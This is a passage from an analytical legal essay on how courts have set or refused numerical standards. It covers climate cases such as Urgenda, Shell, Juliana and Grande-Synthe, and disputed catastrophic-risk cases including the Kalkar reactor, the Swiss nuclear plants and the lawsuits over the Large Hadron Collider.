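Here E is the country's allowed emissions, T is the lenient end of its range, S is the strict end and p is the fraction. For a 1.5°C pathway, countries had 23.4 gigatonnes to share after the study set aside land use, aviation and shipping, so p had to be 72 percent. For 1.8°C, they had 31.9 gigatonnes and p was 56 percent. Both results imply that the world would emit only about 8 gigatonnes if every country kept to the strict end of its range.

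On this calculation, emissions from Germany, France and the United Kingdom would have to be below zero by 2030, and those from the United States and Japan at about zero. Of the G20 countries, only India could emit more than it did when the study appeared. The researchers took the principles from the law, but they decided themselves to move every country by an equal fraction.

*Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions* (Azar and Johansson, 2024) converted the results for 1.5°C into tonnes per person. The world average was 2.8 tonnes.

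| Country | Emissions per person in 2019 (tonnes) | "Fair" emissions per person in 2030 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 21.1 | 5 to 8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.1 | 5 to 8 |
| United States | 19.6 | about 0 |
| Sweden | 5.0 | about −5 |
| India | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Ghana | 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.5 |

It is hard to think of a principle of fairness that gives a Saudi more than twice as much as a Ghanaian, and a Swede far less than either. Azar and Johansson suspect that some grandfathering survived in the data. Rajamani and colleagues had acknowledged that nearly all such allocation methods start from a country's historical emissions, and had excluded only those that relied on them most heavily. *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont et al., 2023) later applied equity rules at once, without starting from current emissions, and found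 that this considerably changed how much rich countries owed relative to one another.

The formula may also introduce a distortion. If two countries share a lenient end of 4 tonnes per person, but the strict end is 2 tonnes for one and −8 for the other, the formula gives them about 2.6 and −4.6 tonnes respectively, even if most studies put the two countries close together.

A court cannot avoid the problem by accepting only the result for its own country, because the shares divide a single total. A generous allowance for Saudi Arabia leaves less for Sweden. Azar and Johansson also cite research in which Sweden's present target is roughly in line with 1.5°C if everyone gets an equal share, but far too weak if the effort depends on ability to pay. A Swedish judge looking for a minimum might therefore find no breach, while one who adopted the 2021 study would have to require negative emissions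 by 2030.

Claimants have used these studies, so far without much success. The Swedish youth group Aurora based its claim on the method, but in 2025 Sweden's Supreme Court ruled that the case could not go ahead in the form the group had chosen. Young Portuguese claimants used much the same method against 33 countries at the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible in 2024. Neither court ruled on whether the method was sound.

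Greenpeace's demand for net zero by 2030 in the Bonaire case was close to what the studies recommend. According to Verfassungsblog, an academic blog on constitutional law, cuts that the Netherlands paid for abroad would have counted towards that target. The judges did not go beyond the 43 percent in the UN texts. The German Constitutional Court did use a budget based on equal shares per person, but that budget came from the government's official advisers, and the court would not treat it as a strict limit.

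### Science that governments had accepted

The 25 to 40 percent range in *Urgenda* also came from studies that used various rules to divide the effort. Its scientific basis was not obviously firmer than that of the 2021 study, but a series of UN decisions supported it. The Dutch Supreme Court was fairly open about relying on such support. *Staying within Atmospheric and Judicial Limits* reports the judges' holding that a court can define a country's "minimum fair share" from the "widely supported view of states and international organizations", a view "also based on the insights of climate science". The standard that succeeded in court therefore combined science with governments' endorsement.

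In the Dutch cases, neither scientific support nor governments' endorsement was enough by itself. Governments had endorsed the European Union's 20 percent target, but the state could give no scientific reason for lowering its own target to that level. Greenpeace had scientific calculations supporting a much deeper cut, but they relied on a rule for sharing emissions that governments had never accepted.

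Endorsement can also protect a government. In September 2026 the EU's General Court rejected a case in which two environmental organisations had tried to use a regulation on environmental review to challenge the level of EU climate ambition. Eckes and Mähönen (2026), in *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU’s Climate Ambition?*, explain that claimants cannot use that regulation to indirectly challenge a level set by the EU legislature. The ruling concerned one legal procedure and did not establish that the targets are sufficient.

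Mayer's objection still holds in one important respect, because the judges themselves applied these collective figures to a single country. Eckes and colleagues see building enforceable standards from open-ended norms and IPCC science as part of an emerging best practice for courts. Mayer calls much the same reasoning an unacknowledged value judgment. Both descriptions seem accurate, and the judges would have lost little by admitting they were making a judgment about fairness.

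Few such rulings exist, and they usually involved both scientific support and government endorsement, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The combination also seems to matter mainly when a court wants to use a number as the minimum. The German court relied on an estimate that parliament had never adopted, and the Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland without any agreed Swiss share.

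For other dangers, much depends on whether the scientific measure, the government promise or both are missing. If experts agree on a safe limit that governments have never accepted, a state can reply that the limit reflects somebody else's view of acceptable risk. If governments have made a promise with no scientific measure behind it, a claimant can hold them to its wording but will struggle to prove that the promise was too weak. If both are missing but the state has a plan, a court could still ask whether that plan is consistent, detailed and more ambitious than the last one.

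## What happened in climate cases where no agreed figure existed?

Courts do not always need an agreed figure to rule against a government. In Ireland, France and England, claimants have won without asking judges to take any number from climate science. Several other claimants have lost where no agreed figure existed, most prominently against Shell, but the judges usually had reasons besides the missing figure.

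### Shell: a duty without a percentage

Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth) and six other organisations sued Shell to make it cut its CO2 emissions by 45 percent between 2019 and 2030. The district court in The Hague ordered this cut in 2021. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order on 12 November 2024 and dismissed all the claims.

Human rights mainly bind states, not companies like Shell. But Dutch judges use the values behind those rights to interpret the general duty of care in private law, so the appeal raised much the same questions as *Urgenda*.

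The appeal judges readily accepted that climate change is dangerous and that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. They looked at how severe the threat was, how much Shell had contributed to it and how much it could do about it. Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century, so they expected more of it than of most companies. They also rejected Shell's argument that only legislators may decide on emission cuts, because neither the European nor the Dutch legislature had meant its climate rules to be exhaustive.

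One part of the claim against Shell failed for a reason unrelated to scientific consensus. That part covered emissions from Shell's own sites and from the energy it buys, which the claimants put at about 5 percent of the total. Shell had promised to halve these emissions between 2016 and 2030, and both sides accepted that this was more than the claimants were asking for. Shell had cut them by 31 percent by the end of 2023, and the judges saw no sign that it would miss its target.

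Most of the emissions Shell reports come from customers burning the oil and gas it sells. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted a broad consensus that the world must cut emissions by 45 percent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but refused to apply that average to a single company. One reason was that a company's reported emissions can rise while the world's fall. Suppose a power station emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year by burning another company's coal. If it switches to gas from Shell, it might emit about 5 million. World emissions would fall by 5 million tonnes, while Shell's reported emissions would rise by 5 million. Many of Shell's customers are also in transport and buildings, where the judges thought alternatives to fossil fuels would take longer to arrive.

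### Why the judges did not choose the lowest figure

The court then considered whether scientists agreed on a percentage for oil and gas. The parties cited projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the UN Environment Programme, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (a think tank) and the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group. Shell also cited the expected effect of the European Union's climate laws.

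| Projection | Cut in oil by 2030 | Cut in gas by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| IEA, 2023 update | 28% | 23% |
| UN Environment Programme, 2021, as the claimants calculated it | 36% | 28% |
| International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2022 | 30% | 30% |
| Tyndall Centre, 2022, richest producing countries | 74% | 74% |
| Tyndall Centre, 2022, poorest producing countries | 14% | 14% |
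| EU climate laws, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |

These figures are not fully comparable, since some measure production and others measure emissions from burning the fuel. The claimants converted a selection of figures to a common base year and got ranges of 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas. Shell disputed the conversion. The judges concluded that the experts disagreed too much, and noted that the IEA had changed its own figures within two years. They also declined to adopt the IEA's projection as a compromise, because the agency had never meant it as a legal standard for one company.

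A contributor to a University of Amsterdam (2024) blog asked why the court had not set a minimum, since everyone agreed that Shell had to act and none of the percentages in the judgment was zero. The claimants' last fallback was a cut of 25 percent, below every figure in their converted ranges. In *Urgenda*, the courts chose the bottom of the range for much the same reason.

A minimum would have been harder to defend here, though. The claimants' fallback of 25 percent is below the converted ranges, but it is above both of the IEA's figures for gas and more than double the lowest figure in the table, 12 percent for oil. A minimum for the whole industry is also not a minimum for each company, because one firm can grow while the industry shrinks. In *Urgenda*, the state had to justify doing less than its group, but the appeal court did not put that burden on Shell. Governments had also endorsed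 the *Urgenda* range, but the claimants against Shell could not point to a percentage for oil and gas companies with that endorsement.

The claimants could not use the precautionary principle to fill the gap either. The court held that the principle deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, such as emitting CO2. Here the consequences were clear but the standard was uncertain, and the judges thought that precaution did not justify imposing such a standard on a private party. In effect, they allowed precaution to help show that a risk is real, but not to help set the minimum a defendant must do. The German Constitutional Court had been less strict in *Neubauer*, where it required parliament to take uncertain budget estimates into account. But that order required a state to plan, whereas the Shell claimants wanted a private company to meet a fixed percentage.

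### A second reason for Shell's victory

The claim might have failed even if experts had agreed on a figure. The court also found that an order to cut customers' emissions would not be effective, so the claimants had no sufficient interest in obtaining one.

About a third of the emissions in question came from oil and gas that Shell produced itself, and the rest from fuel it bought from others and resold. The 2021 order had let Shell choose how to comply, and the claimants had not challenged this. Shell could therefore comply by reselling less fuel. Other traders would take over those sales, and customers would burn the same fuel. Shell's economic expert pointed to Enron, a large energy trader whose collapse in 2001 had affected the spot oil market for only a few months.

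The claimants' experts replied that Shell was much harder to replace than Enron. They cited research suggesting that if the United States stopped issuing licences for fossil fuel extraction, world consumption would fall by 20% to 60% of the lost American production. The judges were not persuaded, because the research was about limits on a whole country's production, not one company's sales.

This part of the judgment depends heavily on how the claimants framed their case. The judges found it plausible that the world must limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand for them, and said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care. They did not decide the point because the claimants had asked only for percentage cuts. Milieudefensie has since started a second case against Shell, over new fields. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Background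 of the Shell litigation*, sees it as part of a trend in which claimants try to compel specific conduct instead of an overall outcome. A court would not need a percentage to order a company not to open a field, but the claimant would still have to show why that field would take total supply too high.

### The appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard the appeal in the first case on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal court had weighed a broad set of legal and factual considerations to decide whether Shell had a duty, but had then looked only for scientific consensus on a percentage to decide what the duty required. He called these questions "two sides of the same normative coin" and said that the same broad test should apply to both (Milieudefensie, 2026). Milieudefensie's published speaking notes list the international climate regime,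 the law on dangerous negligence and human rights as sources of a reduction duty, alongside consistent scientific findings.

Shell responds that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits for a company, as Insurance Journal reported. Shell had argued earlier that a court order would not reduce customers' demand for fuel.

Cox is right that courts regularly decide what vague duties require without waiting for experts to agree. A judge can find that a driver took a bend too fast for the conditions even though no scientist has published the correct speed for it. But the considerations that established Shell's duty do not determine a percentage. They could support a finding that Shell must do more than the average company, or that it must explain why it is doing less. To reach 45 percent, the judges would still have to choose a starting figure, which they could do openly, as Mayer recommends, or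 by taking a minimum.

The Supreme Court will examine only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. To revive the claim, Milieudefensie must also overturn the finding that an order would be ineffective. If the court upholds the dismissal on that ground alone, it might not decide whether a judge needs scientific consensus.

An advocate general, an independent adviser to the court, gives an opinion before the judges rule. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the opinion had been published. Chambers expected the opinion in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, and the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Insurance Journal expected a decision in early 2027. The Supreme Court could also refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice or send the case back to an appeal court.

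Shell's case illustrates a wider difficulty. Courts that accept a company's duty in principle struggle to say how much it must cut and how fast, and they cite scientific uncertainty, according to a commentary from the London School of Economics (LSE). Judges have less trouble saying which emissions a company must answer for. The Hague appeal court accepted that Shell has some responsibility for what its customers burn, and a Paris court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for its customers' emissions, as reported by Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

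### BMW and Mercedes-Benz: no budget in the law

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, dismissed climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz on 23 March 2026. Three directors of the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe wanted to stop the carmakers from selling new combustion-engine cars worldwide after October 2030. They applied the *Neubauer* argument about future restrictions on freedom to the companies' use of the carbon budget.

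The German judges replied that no emissions budget existed for a single carmaker. They said a budget could be derived from the Paris Agreement and German law for the world or for Germany as a whole, "but not for individual actors or even just the transport sector" (translation by Clean Energy Wire). The Dutch judges in the Shell case also lacked a figure to apply, but they were looking for a percentage that scientists agreed on. The German judges wanted a limit that the law had assigned to the company, which an expert consensus would not have supplied.

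Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff criticise this reasoning in *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). *Neubauer* also lacked a statutory national carbon budget, but the Constitutional Court worked with an estimate. The civil judges could have tried the same for BMW, though the Shell case suggests they might not have succeeded.

The Climate Litigation Database's *No right to early combustion engine phase-out* (2026) summarises the carmakers' other defences, which would have worked even if a budget had existed. The court held that parliament, not the companies, would be responsible for any future restrictions on freedom. The companies also complied with an EU regulation on the sale of new cars, and the judges would not add stricter obligations. They also considered a civil lawsuit between two parties a poor place to balance climate protection against everyone else's interests.

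The missing budget was one of the court's reasons, but a scientific figure for BMW would probably not have changed the result. The claim was also unusual because the claimants did not allege that emissions would damage their health or property, so the ruling is little guide to how the court would treat a more direct claim.

### Juliana: a number the judges would not use

Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in *Juliana v. United States* in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels despite knowing the danger. They wanted the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and help meet a specific target, a CO2 concentration in the air below 350 parts per million by 2100. The concentration was already above 410 when the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in January 2020.

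The limit of 350 came from research led by the climate scientist James Hansen, who joined the lawsuit as guardian for future generations. It was stricter than the limits governments had adopted. It also applied to the whole planet's atmosphere, so a court would still have needed a way to work out the American contribution.

All three appeal judges took the danger seriously. The two in the majority accepted that the government had long known about it, that some claimants had suffered concrete harm, and that there was enough evidence for a trial on whether federal policy had contributed to that harm. But claimants in American federal courts must also show that a court can redress their injury. The majority doubted that the requested order would redress it, and also held that the order was beyond their power because an effective plan would involve many policy decisions that the constitution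 leaves to Congress and the president.

The majority also considered telling the government to write a plan and letting it choose the content. Judges would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough, and might have to supervise it for decades. The majority relied partly on *Rucho*, the districting case, although it did not formally call climate change a political question.

Judge Josephine Staton dissented, arguing that the constitution does not allow the government to bring about the nation's destruction. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approached. She thought the standard was "the amount of fossil-fuel emissions that will irreparably devastate our Nation", and that scientific evidence could establish that amount. In her view, the judges did not have to settle it on appeal, because the claimants had offered enough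 evidence for a trial on whether it could be determined. She also pointed to school desegregation, where federal courts had supervised slow and politically difficult reforms without a complete plan at the start.

Staton answers the objection about the missing standard well, but the objection about judicial power less well. Even if every climate scientist had endorsed 350 parts per million, somebody would still have had to choose between taxes, bans and new power lines. The Dutch judges in *Urgenda* ordered a result and left the means to the state. The American majority would not do the same, because checking the result would draw the court into policy. An agreed national percentage would have made the check simpler, so the lack of one probably hurt the claimants, but the majority's view of a judge's role hurt them more. The claimants later narrowed their case to focus on a declaration that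 the government was violating their rights, but the same court ordered its dismissal in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

### Ireland: a plan too vague to judge

A 2015 Irish law required the government to publish a plan that would "specify" how the country would move to a low-carbon economy by 2050. The government published one in 2017, and the environmental group Friends of the Irish Environment challenged it in court.

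The Irish Supreme Court unanimously struck the plan down in July 2020. It held that the plan had to be detailed enough for a reasonable and interested member of the public to understand how the government intended to reach the 2050 goal and to judge whether that was realistic. Too many of the plan's policies were vague or amounted to promises of further research, and it gave little idea of what would happen in later decades.

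The parties agreed on the basic climate science, and the judges did not need an emissions percentage to see that the plan lacked detail. They said that deciding what climate policy to adopt was the government's job, but that whether the plan met the statute was a question of law. The group's human rights arguments failed because an organisation has no right to life of its own, so the group won only under the statute.

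A government can respond to such a ruling with a plan that is specific but weak. Ireland's parliament went further in 2021 and adopted two measures the court had not ordered: a target of cutting emissions by 51 percent between 2018 and 2030, and five-year limits on national emissions.

### France and England: governments held to their own numbers

French law required a 40 percent cut in emissions between 1990 and 2030. Grande-Synthe, a low-lying coastal town near Dunkirk, asked the government to do more to reach that target and went to court when it got no response. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled in the town's favour in July 2021.

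The judges considered whether France was on course to meet its 40 percent target, not whether the target was enough. Emissions had fallen by only 0.9 percent in 2019, and the larger fall in 2020 was mostly due to the pandemic. The government had loosened its emissions limit for 2019 to 2023 and postponed much of the effort, so emissions would have to fall by 12 percent between 2024 and 2028. The government admitted that existing measures would not reach the 2030 target. The court gave it until 31 March 2022 to take further measures, and in 2023 found that it still had not done enough and set a new deadline.

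The court relied on official advisers' assessments of whether France would meet its target, and such forecasts can also be uncertain. But experts did not have to agree on a safe level of warming or on France's fair share, because the legislature had already chosen the target.

Two English rulings looked more closely at how ministers make their plans. In Britain, a "carbon budget" is a legal limit on the country's emissions over five years. Parliament approves each budget after an independent expert committee gives advice. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the minister to prepare policies that will keep emissions within these limits.

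In July 2022 the High Court in London found the government's Net Zero Strategy unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies with measurable effects would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for 2033 to 2037. The minister had approved the strategy without knowing how much each policy would contribute, and so could not properly judge whether the strategy would work or how to make up the remaining 5 percent. Parliament had not received the figures either. The judge did not require the measurable policies to add up to 100 percent, but held that the minister needed enough information to decide rationally.

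The government wrote a second plan, which the High Court also found unlawful in May 2024. This time the minister had assumed, without enough evidence, that every policy would achieve its full effect. If a plan's policies add up to exactly the required cut, the plan will fail if even one policy falls short and no other does better than expected.

The two English judges checked the government's arithmetic and whether the minister had seen the risks in it, but neither set an emissions limit. A court could do the same for other dangers wherever a law requires a minister to reach a stated goal and explain how, but it would have much less to check without such a law.

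Judges can also stop a single project because the authorities did not study its effects properly. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three North Sea oilfields. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) examines what the court required of environmental impact assessments, the studies that precede such approvals, and finds both advances and setbacks for transparent and accountable decisions.

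In the Irish, French and English cases, a legislature had already required the government to produce a plan or reach a target, and the judges enforced that requirement. The claimants who lost had asked for a limit that no legislature had set for the defendant. Only the judges in the Shell case gave the lack of scientific agreement as a main reason for refusing.

| Case | Figure available | Use the court made of it | Outcome |
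|---|---|---|---|
| Shell (Netherlands, 2024) | Global average of 45%; disputed figures for oil and gas | Accepted the average for the world, but not for one company | Duty to cut emissions, but no order; appeal pending |
| BMW and Mercedes-Benz (Germany, 2026) | Budgets for the world and for Germany, none for a carmaker | Treated the lack of a legal budget for the companies as one of several grounds | Claims dismissed |
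| *Juliana* (United States, 2020) | 350 parts per million, from the claimants' experts | None; the majority thought the remedy beyond its power | Claim dismissed |
| Friends of the Irish Environment (Ireland, 2020) | A 2050 goal in law | Checked whether the plan explained how to reach it | Plan struck down |
| Grande-Synthe (France, 2021) | Target of 40% by 2030 in law | Checked whether existing measures would reach it | Order to take further measures |
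| Carbon plan rulings (England, 2022 and 2024) | Five-year emission limits in law | Checked the information and assumptions behind the plans | Both plans unlawful |

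## How have courts judged grave dangers whose probability was disputed?

Governments in the climate cases rarely denied that the danger was real, so those rulings are little guide to how judges decide when experts disagree about whether a disaster could happen at all, or when nobody can put a probability on it. Judges have faced that problem in cases about nuclear reactors, a particle accelerator, a rubbish tip full of methane and buried toxic waste. They did not require claimants to prove a numerical probability, but most claimants who feared a disaster that had not yet begun still lost.

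### A state may act, or a state must act

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not excuse delay when harm may be serious or irreversible. It has two forms. The permissive form allows a state to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it dangerous, and a company that loses money from the restriction cannot overturn it just because the evidence is incomplete. The mandatory form requires the state to act, and people at risk can go to court if it does not.

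Someone suing over a neglected danger needs the mandatory form of precaution, a duty to act, which is less settled. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article about AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and supports a duty to act under the right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even a judge who accepts the duty must decide how much evidence triggers it, since nearly every activity carries some conceivable danger.

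German nuclear law illustrates the difference between the two forms. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to make the German parliament stop a reactor. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, parliament sped up the country's exit from nuclear power, and the power companies sued. In 2016 the same court largely sided with parliament, saying that lawmakers could respond to the accident without any new findings about the danger from German reactors.

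### Kalkar and the risk that citizens must accept

In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it uses, at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A farmer living within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have written more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

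In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. The court read the act as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still for accidents with worse consequences. It set no maximum probability and no fixed ratio between probability and harm.

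It also did not require certainty. The state must guard against a danger until practical reason can exclude it. Any possibility that remains is "residual risk", which all citizens have to bear as part of living in a technological society. Residual risk in this sense is the possibility that present knowledge is wrong, rather than a small, measured probability.

The farmer's case raised the wider question of whether breeder reactors were a good idea. The judges said that only the future would tell, and that they could not replace the political branches' assessment with their own because "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist". This reasoning resembles the American objection that a case lacks a manageable standard, but the German court used it to uphold the law rather than to decline the case.

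The court did attach a condition. Where reasonable doubts are possible, every organ of the state must try to recognise dangers in time, and parliament would have to act if some probability of the feared harm emerged. But the judges left it to the "responsible political organs" to say when that had happened. A claimant who accuses those organs of ignoring a danger gets little help from a duty that arises only once they acknowledge it. (The reactor never ran. The government abandoned the finished plant in 1991, and it is now an amusement park.)

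### Swiss neighbours without a hearing

People living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station in Switzerland objected when its operator sought a longer licence. The Swiss government rejected their objections, and no court could review its decision. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this violated their right to have a court decide disputes about their civil rights.

In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), residents alleged that a nuclear power station had serious construction defects that nobody could repair. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had not shown that they themselves faced a serious danger that was also "specific and, above all, imminent". It therefore found the link between the station's licence and their physical safety too remote for the right to a hearing to apply.

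In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), neighbours of another Swiss plant brought a similar case, supported by an expert report. The court saw no material difference from the first case, according to a summary on the legal database Lexploria. It considered the safety reports and found that the neighbours' report did not show a specific and imminent danger either.

These decisions are hard on the residents, who had to show an imminent danger to get a hearing where they might have proved it. Imminence is also a poor test for reactor accidents. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance over thirty years is about 3 percent, but the accident is not imminent on any particular day. Foighel (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Foighel*, criticised the majority for treating the dispute as if it were all part of the government's political choice to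 use nuclear energy.

Both cases were about access to a court, and neither settled how safe a reactor must be to satisfy the right to life. A later claimant could therefore still argue that Switzerland had to do more.

### A lawsuit against the end of the world

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to collide protons at much higher energies than any earlier machine. Under some theories of gravity, such collisions could create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one would grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She asked the German courts to make Germany use its seat on CERN's council to limit the machine to energies that older accelerators had reached, at least until experiment or observation had disproved the danger.

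Physicists answered that the collider might not make black holes at all, and that any it did make should evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. They had reasons to expect safety even if the black holes did not evaporate. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm, and if tiny black holes could destroy whole bodies in space, certain dense stars that astronomers observe could not exist.

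The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up the complaint, but the law it set out was more favourable to the complainant than the result suggests. Under that law, the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Scientists must be able to rule out, for practical purposes, an apocalyptic outcome of a research project. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way a catastrophe could occur, or experts cannot fully rule one out, the state must take precautions and, if it is taking part in the activity, stop doing so.

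She lost because the judges thought she had not shown that there was a danger. They expected a claimant to:

- give a coherent account of how the harm would come about
- engage with the evidence against it, at a suitable level of expertise
- avoid relying on assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field
- describe a mechanism that others could check independently, not one made up for the occasion

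By her own account, some of her additional hypotheses had not appeared in a scientific publication and existed only in the roughest outline. The judges found that neither a few isolated warnings nor a general distrust of physics was enough. They also rejected the idea that the state had to refute every warning, because the state could then no longer tell serious warnings from prophecies.

The feared harm, however large, did not make up for the missing mechanism by which the collider would cause it. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by describing a terrible enough result. The court contrasted the collider with its nuclear cases, in which nobody doubted that a reactor holds lethal radioactive material and the parties disputed whether engineers could contain it.

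The judges held that weighing the competing scientific views was the government's job. As they understood the papers before them, the minority scientists claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority thought the models had been refuted. A court could check that the government had used the available knowledge and carried out a proper risk analysis, but it could not substitute its own scientific opinion. A later German ruling against the same woman relied on CERN's safety reports from 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

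It is less clear what the court would do if a sizeable minority of qualified experts published a coherent explanation of how the harm could occur and the majority found it unlikely but not impossible. The court's test for apocalyptic harm supports a duty to act, while its deference to the government's assessment weighs against one. The judges did not have to choose between the two in the collider case.

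### The same fear in an American court

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. They feared that it would create black holes, turn the Earth into "strange matter", or set off a runaway reaction through hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles. They relied on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions".

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a case about the Large Hadron Collider because American involvement in the project did not amount to a major federal action. She noted that American agencies had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had helped build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets. She also held that a European statement of the precautionary principle did not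 bind the United States, since nothing had made it part of American law.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit relied on a different ground in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Wagner needed to show a "credible threat of harm" but had alleged only potential adverse consequences. The US government also did not control CERN, so an order against the government would not have stopped the collider.

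According to Tan, writing for a law review's blog, the government also argued that the injury was not personal to Sancho, because the event would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. The appeal judges did not adopt this argument. If courts accepted it, dangers that threatened more people would be harder to challenge.

### Johnson's questions for a judge who cannot follow the physics

No court reached the merits of the collider dispute. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considers how a judge could have done so, starting with an American precedent from 1946. A railway in Kentucky wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the tracks. Similar numbers of experts testified for each side. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only if it hit a passing train.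 The appeal court accepted that such a disaster was unlikely but reversed the decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Taken literally, that sentence would let a judge stop almost anything, including the trains. A judge could limit it by multiplying the probability of disaster by the loss and comparing the result with the benefits of going ahead, but Johnson shows why this fails when the disaster is the end of the world. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Physicists had said that the collider posed no risk "of any significance", which is consistent with either probability.

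Assigning a finite value to the loss does not help much. The American judge Richard Posner had done so for an earlier accelerator on Long Island, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in each of ten years, or about one in a million overall. When Johnson changed two of Posner's rough guesses, the yearly benefit of the research and the value of a life, the answer reversed.

| Assumptions | Benefits minus costs | Loss from extinction | Expected loss | Result |
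|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner: $250 million a year in benefits, $50,000 per life | $0.4 billion | $500 trillion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Johnson: $350 million a year, $35,000 per life | $1.3 billion | $180 trillion | $0.18 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| The same, with Posner's doubling for future lives | $1.3 billion | $350 trillion | $0.35 billion | +$0.95 billion |
| Posner's benefits, $5 million per life | $0.4 billion | $30,000 trillion | $30 billion | −$29.6 billion |

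Posner doubled the loss to allow for people not yet born. Johnson seems to have missed that step, so the third row adds it. The correction does not affect the argument, since the project still looks worthwhile on one set of guesses and wasteful on another. All four rows use the same probability of disaster, so agreement on that probability would not have settled what a judge should do.

The usual rules on expert evidence don't help either. American judges ask whether a theory can be tested and whether scientists generally accept it. Here the only direct test was to run the machine, and the scientists in question were the ones who wanted to run the experiment.

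Johnson therefore proposes that judges assess the people and the reasoning behind a safety assurance, including whether the underlying theory is too new to rely on. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, but two years later theorists found that the collider might. A 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating, but a leading expert questioned in 2004 whether they would. The 2008 argument from dense stars was only a year old when Johnson wrote.

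The judge would also look for ordinary mistakes in the scientific work, and for groupthink and other organisational failings. Investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster had blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. Finally, the judge would ask who had written the safety studies. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes had a CERN affiliation. Johnson also points out that physicists who assessed the Long Island accelerator had regarded a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "comfortable", although with six billion people alive this meant an expected loss of 1.2 million lives.

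A judge can answer these questions without understanding the equations. But the answers show only how far to trust an assurance, not how likely the disaster is. If everyone who wrote the safety studies works for the laboratory, black holes are no more dangerous, but the court has less reason to trust the studies. That could justify ordering an independent review, but it is a weaker reason to shut a machine down, especially since much advanced research relies on new theory and a small group of specialists. Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider.

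The approach would fit fairly easily into German law. The Constitutional Court requires the government to carry out a proper risk analysis, and judges could ask whether an analysis is proper if it relies mainly on the people who want to go ahead.

### Methane, cyanide and buried waste

Claimants have done better at the European Court of Human Rights with more ordinary dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), families had built homes without permission beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. An expert report for a local court warned in 1991 that methane was building up in the tip and that nothing was in place to prevent an explosion. The methane exploded in April 1993 and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. The European Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew about the danger and could have installed a system to draw off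 the gas.

The report did not predict when the explosion would happen, and the judges did not ask how probable it had been in any given year. It was enough that the Turkish authorities knew of a real and immediate risk, much as in *Osman*, although they had to protect everyone living by the tip rather than one identified victim.

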